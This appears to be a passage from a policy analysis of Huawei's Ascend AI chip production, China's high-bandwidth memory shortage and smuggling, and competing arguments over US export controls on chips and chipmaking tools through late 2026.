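The bigger difference is the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei designed to cope with the shortage. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei uses it mainly for reading prompts, which needs less bandwidth than writing answers because the chip processes many tokens each time it fetches data. The 950DT has the same logic dies but two and a half times the 950PR's bandwidth, so it is better suited to writing answers.

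A chip that mostly processes prompts is still useful. In Huawei's CloudMatrix test with DeepSeek-R1, 96 of the 256 chips only processed prompts. But such a chip is less flexible than a 910C, so counting the two equally makes Huawei's recovery look stronger than it is.

It is unclear what type of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). Epoch AI believes it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photo of the chip shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

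### Where more HBM could come from

CXMT has plenty of factory space but uses little of it for HBM. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that HBM took 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. It forecasts that HBM will take 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

One reason for the slow start is that ordinary memory is so profitable. It is scarce worldwide, and CXMT, which sold almost nothing else, had an operating margin of about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing includes no HBM project. The forecast by Wang and colleagues depends partly on the Chinese government pushing CXMT to give up some of this profit.

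The other problem is yield. An HBM stack has eight or more layers of memory, and a crack or a bad connection in one of them can ruin the whole stack. For CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent.

Later reports suggest this was realistic. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer generation. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said that as little as 20 percent of it was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives Reuters' full range as 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT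 expected to start limited production within two months. One of the two people said its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November. Downing also notes that Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM but does not name a source. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore prove too high.

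Huawei appears to be planning to keep relying on foreign memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Neither Korean company may sell this memory to China, so smugglers have it attached to nearly worthless processors abroad, and workshops in China remove it with heat. Many memory stacks crack or warp along the way.

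A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Four units would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a complete Ascend 950DT. The Information's report gives no volumes and relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but a severe memory shortage at Huawei and its competitors would explain a price increase this large. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent, according to Popa.

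Huawei is also working on a new kind of HBM and will present the design at a chip conference in February 2027. 王 reports that the design bonds five layers directly to one another and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) similarly reports twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products. More connections would let Huawei get high bandwidth from slower memory. Wang and colleagues expect custom memory from Huawei and CXMT to remove China's disadvantage in bandwidth. But Huawei would still need enough memory wafers, and bonding several layers directly makes good yields harder to achieve. It is also unclear whether the design is meant for Ascend chips.

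### McGuire's objection

McGuire disputes Patel's argument but accepts that large systems work. He told ChinaTalk that when he and his colleagues analyzed the question for the US government, they assumed China could connect its chips without losing performance. In his view, "what matters is how many racks can you make."

Huawei's 2025 production strongly supports this objection. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would have filled about 2,100 CloudMatrix systems. Each system has 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL72 rack on paper, so together they would have equaled about 3,500 of those racks, which hold about 250,000 Blackwell chips. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips that year, though not all of them were Blackwells.

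McGuire expected the gap to grow, and worked out what Huawei would need to match Nvidia in 2027. He assumed that both companies would make only their best chips, and that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei would then need about 200 million chips. He calculated that making them would take 11 million wafers a year, assuming yields of 30 percent at the factory and 75 percent in packaging.

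McGuire's total of 11 million wafers is consistent with a chip that has one large die, at about 80 dies per wafer. A chip with two such dies would need twice as many wafers. McGuire also assumed that SMIC could give only half its advanced capacity to Ascend chips, but his total seems to leave this out. Including it would double the total capacity SMIC needs. By comparison, SemiAnalysis forecasts 80,000 wafers a month for 2027, or 960,000 a year.

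Some of McGuire's assumptions now look too favorable to Nvidia. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best chips in 2027 at 17.5 times and says Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028. With the smaller gap, Huawei would need about 130 million chips and 7 million wafers, still more than seven times SMIC's expected capacity.

Nvidia supplies customers all over the world, so matching its entire output is a very demanding standard. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether this was the right comparison, McGuire agreed that China could potentially make one company competitive at home by giving it most of the chips. His calculation is a good argument against the idea that Huawei could replace Nvidia, but it doesn't rule out a few very large Chinese systems.

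Epoch AI, which relies less on roadmaps, estimates Huawei's computing power in 2026 at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million. At the end of the range most favorable to Huawei, the share is 6 percent.

The estimate for Huawei is the sum of its sources of memory. The figure of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs comes from a report on Huawei's plans, and the estimate assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and 80 percent of smuggled memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it inferred the volume from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors. But smuggled memory is only part of the total, and Huawei would stay below 8 percent even if its entire production doubled.

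H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. They leave out memory bandwidth, networking and software, so they don't reflect the advantages of a large system. They also count an Ascend 950PR the same as a 950DT, although the 950PR has slower memory.

### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, doubling performance each time. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970 to use one that fits 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

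A chip with twice as much silicon may perform twice as well, but SMIC can make only half as many from the same wafers. The chips on Huawei's roadmap can therefore improve much more than the company's total computing power does. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, about four years after the B200 appeared.

Huawei hopes to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and plans to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. In Epoch AI's example, where 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of two-layer phone chips would work. At the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of two-layer chips made from 800 mm² dies would work.

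More memory would help Huawei, but by a smaller amount each year. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over those years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Huawei's production from Chinese HBM would therefore stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's, although its share of memory bandwidth would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 percent.

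Epoch AI also considered a much faster expansion, in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

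## What the argument implies for export controls

Patel wants stricter export controls. He told ChinaTalk that Washington had got "the order of operations completely wrong" with its H20 ban of April 2025, which took revenue from Nvidia while SMIC and CXMT could still buy advanced chipmaking tools.

### Tools before chips

Patel would first restrict chipmaking equipment and the subsystems inside it. He would also restrict metrology equipment, which measures wafers and finds defects. He described metrology as entirely a US industry and barely subject to export controls. A ban would probably hurt SMIC's yield, because the company would struggle to find and fix defects. Patel also said that restricting certain chemicals could cut off SMIC and factories linked to Huawei. He didn't name the chemicals, and he didn't expect Washington to act.

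Imported tools also help China develop its own. According to Patel, SiCarrier, a toolmaker closely tied to Huawei, improves its machines by running wafers through them and foreign ones side by side and comparing the results. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

By September 2025, Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis had centered their proposals on memory. They wanted the US government to block all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from reaching China and to add CXMT to the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive US technology. They argued that controls on tools for making HBM should cover all of China, because other Chinese companies can take over steps such as stacking and packaging.

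The line between advanced and ordinary tools is hard to draw. SemiAnalysis cites ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV lithography machine that China is allowed to buy for less advanced production. It can print 7 nm-class chips, and probably better ones if the factory can bear the cost. CXMT can similarly replace some restricted HBM tools with slower, older ones.

### Early warnings and late allies

Patel says US officials signaled the HBM restrictions of December 2024 for nine months before imposing them. Companies then had until 31 December to comply. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to China in that last month were enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. The rule could do little to limit Huawei's production until this stock ran low.

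Controls on chipmaking equipment face a different delay. Washington often exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules because their governments have their own controls. SemiAnalysis found that these governments often follow a new US rule six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories can order years' worth of equipment from these companies, and US toolmakers lose the sales. Many important Japanese suppliers earn well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

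Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in government, told ChinaTalk that gaps in them came from industry objections, difficult negotiations with allies and the time it takes to get any rule approved. Patel's preferred order is harder to carry out than the one he criticized, because the US government could stop sales of the H20 by itself but needs the Netherlands and Japan to stop sales of many chipmaking tools.

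### From "failed" to "working"

Patel wrote in the title of his 2023 article on Huawei's phone chip that "US Sanctions Have Failed", but two years later he and his co-authors wrote that "Export controls are working".

Patel's 2023 and 2025 assessments differ partly because he was answering different questions. In 2023, he asked whether the controls had kept SMIC from making 7 nm chips, and they clearly hadn't. In 2025, he asked how many AI chips China could produce. SMIC's success with a phone processor is weak evidence of that capacity, especially when Huawei is short of memory.

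The evidence had also changed. Patel had expected SMIC to produce large numbers of A100-class chips by 2025, but Huawei depended on its stock of dies from TSMC. Washington had also restricted HBM, and the new verdict is mostly based on those restrictions. SemiAnalysis cited the 2025 trade talks as further evidence, because Beijing asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography tools.

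Patel's opinion of the other controls hardly improved. The same 2025 article calls the sanctions on SMIC and CXMT "flimsy".

SemiAnalysis had expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 if nobody smuggled in HBM, but by Epoch AI's estimates it almost doubled. Total computing power grew by only about 50%, because many of the new chips are weaker. Smuggled HBM explains only part of this growth. The HBM controls still seem to have slowed Huawei considerably.

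### The rules in December 2026

The H20 ban lasted three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Washington has since allowed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, has considered applications to sell such chips to China case by case since 15 January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

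Officials normally refuse an export license for any chip with memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second or more, or a "total processing performance" of 21,000 or more. This score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Ascend 910C scores about 12,500 and a Blackwell chip about 40,000, based on the figures in the CloudMatrix comparison.

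If Patel is right, limiting the performance of each chip does little to stop a buyer who can connect many of them. But the January rule also limits volume. A company may ship to China no more than half as many chips of a given model as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the seller must show that exports won't delay American orders.

In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*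 (2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because the government had withheld approval, although several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad. In 2025, SemiAnalysis saw some merit in allowing this, because the United States could cut off access later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now cuts off much of that access. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China. Data centers that already provide such a volume have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

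The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau gave far less warning than it had for HBM. It filed the text on 16 November, three days before the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that the industry had expected some of the changes. SemiAnalysis now thinks Chinese labs may move more of their training to China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would increase demand for Huawei's chips.

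The restrictions on HBM remain. Controls on chipmaking tools are still the weakest area, because the United States has yet to solve the problem of allies adopting them late. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend US equipment controls to allied companies. The Dutch government opposes it, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). EU trade chief Maroš Šefčovič said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. 고 (2026) expects the bill to slow CXMT's progress but also to burden the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China (*삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*).

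Washington has also been slow to restrict sales to subsidiaries of listed firms. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. McGuire welcomed the change because listed firms could previously buy through subsidiaries that the government hadn't named. Six weeks later the department suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

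### Three policies

Jensen Huang shares Patel's view of Huawei's systems but draws a different conclusion. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang argued that China could connect four or ten times as many 7 nm chips because it had so much energy. He said such chips were "essentially Hopper", the generation on which developers had trained most of today's models. He also said that Blackwell was 50 times better than Hopper although its transistors had improved by only about 75 percent, which suggests that a country can make large gains without a new process node.

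Huang's best argument for selling to China is that if developers there have to use Huawei's chips, they will adapt their models to those chips, and countries that adopt the models may then prefer Huawei's hardware to Nvidia's. He says half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that China contributes more open models than any other country. He agrees that the United States should have the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and he doesn't want to sell China everything.

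Nvidia would profit from this policy, and the policy depends on Huawei being able to replace most of the computing power Nvidia would sell. Huang said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and that China had plenty of older HBM, but Huawei's memory shortage and small share of world production suggest otherwise. When his interviewer objected that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, Huang agreed. He acknowledged that sales would give China computing power but said the benefits to American technology were worth it.

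Beijing's handling of the H200 makes those benefits doubtful. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. If the Chinese government will give up that much to reduce its dependence on American technology, US permission to sell may not keep many Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips.

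SemiAnalysis would let Nvidia sell to China, but would allow better chips only once China can make significant volumes of something comparable to the H20E, an H20 with more memory. Its 2025 article opposed an early sale of the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at perhaps half the price, because a Chinese company could buy twice as many. Patel's argument about Huawei's systems uses the same reasoning, that more chips can make up for weaker ones.

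This policy is attractive because Nvidia's sales would add little that China couldn't soon make itself, and Chinese developers would still have a reason to use American chips. Tying export limits to Chinese production would make the production data that SemiAnalysis sells more valuable. Officials would need to know how much China is producing, but SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026 was far below Epoch AI's later estimate, so a limit based on such figures could easily be wrong.

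McGuire wants a fixed limit on the chips Nvidia can sell to China. He told ChinaTalk that allowing sales of chips slightly better than China's best gives the industry a reason to exaggerate what Huawei can do. He doubts that sales would hold Huawei back, because Beijing can make sure that Chinese companies buy every Huawei chip first and then add Nvidia's. His priorities are to keep the HBM controls and tighten those on chipmaking tools.

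McGuire has a professional stake in the controls he worked on, though he has no product to sell. His case is based on the gap in total computing power, which he expects to keep growing as long as China lacks tools and memory. He said it would be "a different conversation" if China could meet its own demand. Both he and SemiAnalysis would tighten the controls on memory and tools, so they disagree mostly about what to sell China before then.

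China's reluctance to import chips has surprised both McGuire and SemiAnalysis. In 2025 McGuire thought Beijing was probably turning down the H20 to get a better offer, and SemiAnalysis expected it to change course once Huawei ran out of HBM. A year later Beijing had a much better offer and Huawei was short of memory, but it still held back most of the H200s. McGuire's other explanation, that Chinese leaders overestimate their own production, now looks more plausible. They may also be accepting a shortage today to build up their own industry.

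### Why the timing of AI progress matters

In his March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said the outcome depends on how soon AI becomes very valuable. He estimated that companies would invest nearly a trillion dollars in American data centers that year, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have ten gigawatts of computing capacity each by the end of 2027. If AI earns enough to pay for this investment, the companies can keep expanding and China will fall further behind. Chinese labs would also find it harder to train on the output of American models, because customers would increasingly receive finished work without the reasoning behind it.

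If the returns disappoint, China gains time to build its own complete chip supply chain and could eventually produce more than the United States and its allies combined. His interviewer summed this up by saying that short timelines favor the United States and long ones favor China. Patel agreed, but added that the United States could win without anyone building artificial general intelligence.

Lithography shows how much time China may need. According to Patel, all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production still uses ASML's DUV machines. He is sure China will be able to make DUV machines without foreign parts by 2030. He guessed that it might make about 100 a year, but called this "a shot in the dark". ASML already makes hundreds. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to produce them in quantity. ASML took five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass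 production in factories.

These estimates complicate Patel's advice to restrict tools before chips. A factory needs time to install a new tool and turn its output into AI systems, and Chinese companies have already stockpiled tools. An imported Nvidia chip is useful almost immediately. If the next two or three years matter most, restricting finished chips and HBM should come first. Patel's order makes more sense if the competition lasts into the 2030s, when China's ability to make its own chips will matter more than how many it can buy today.
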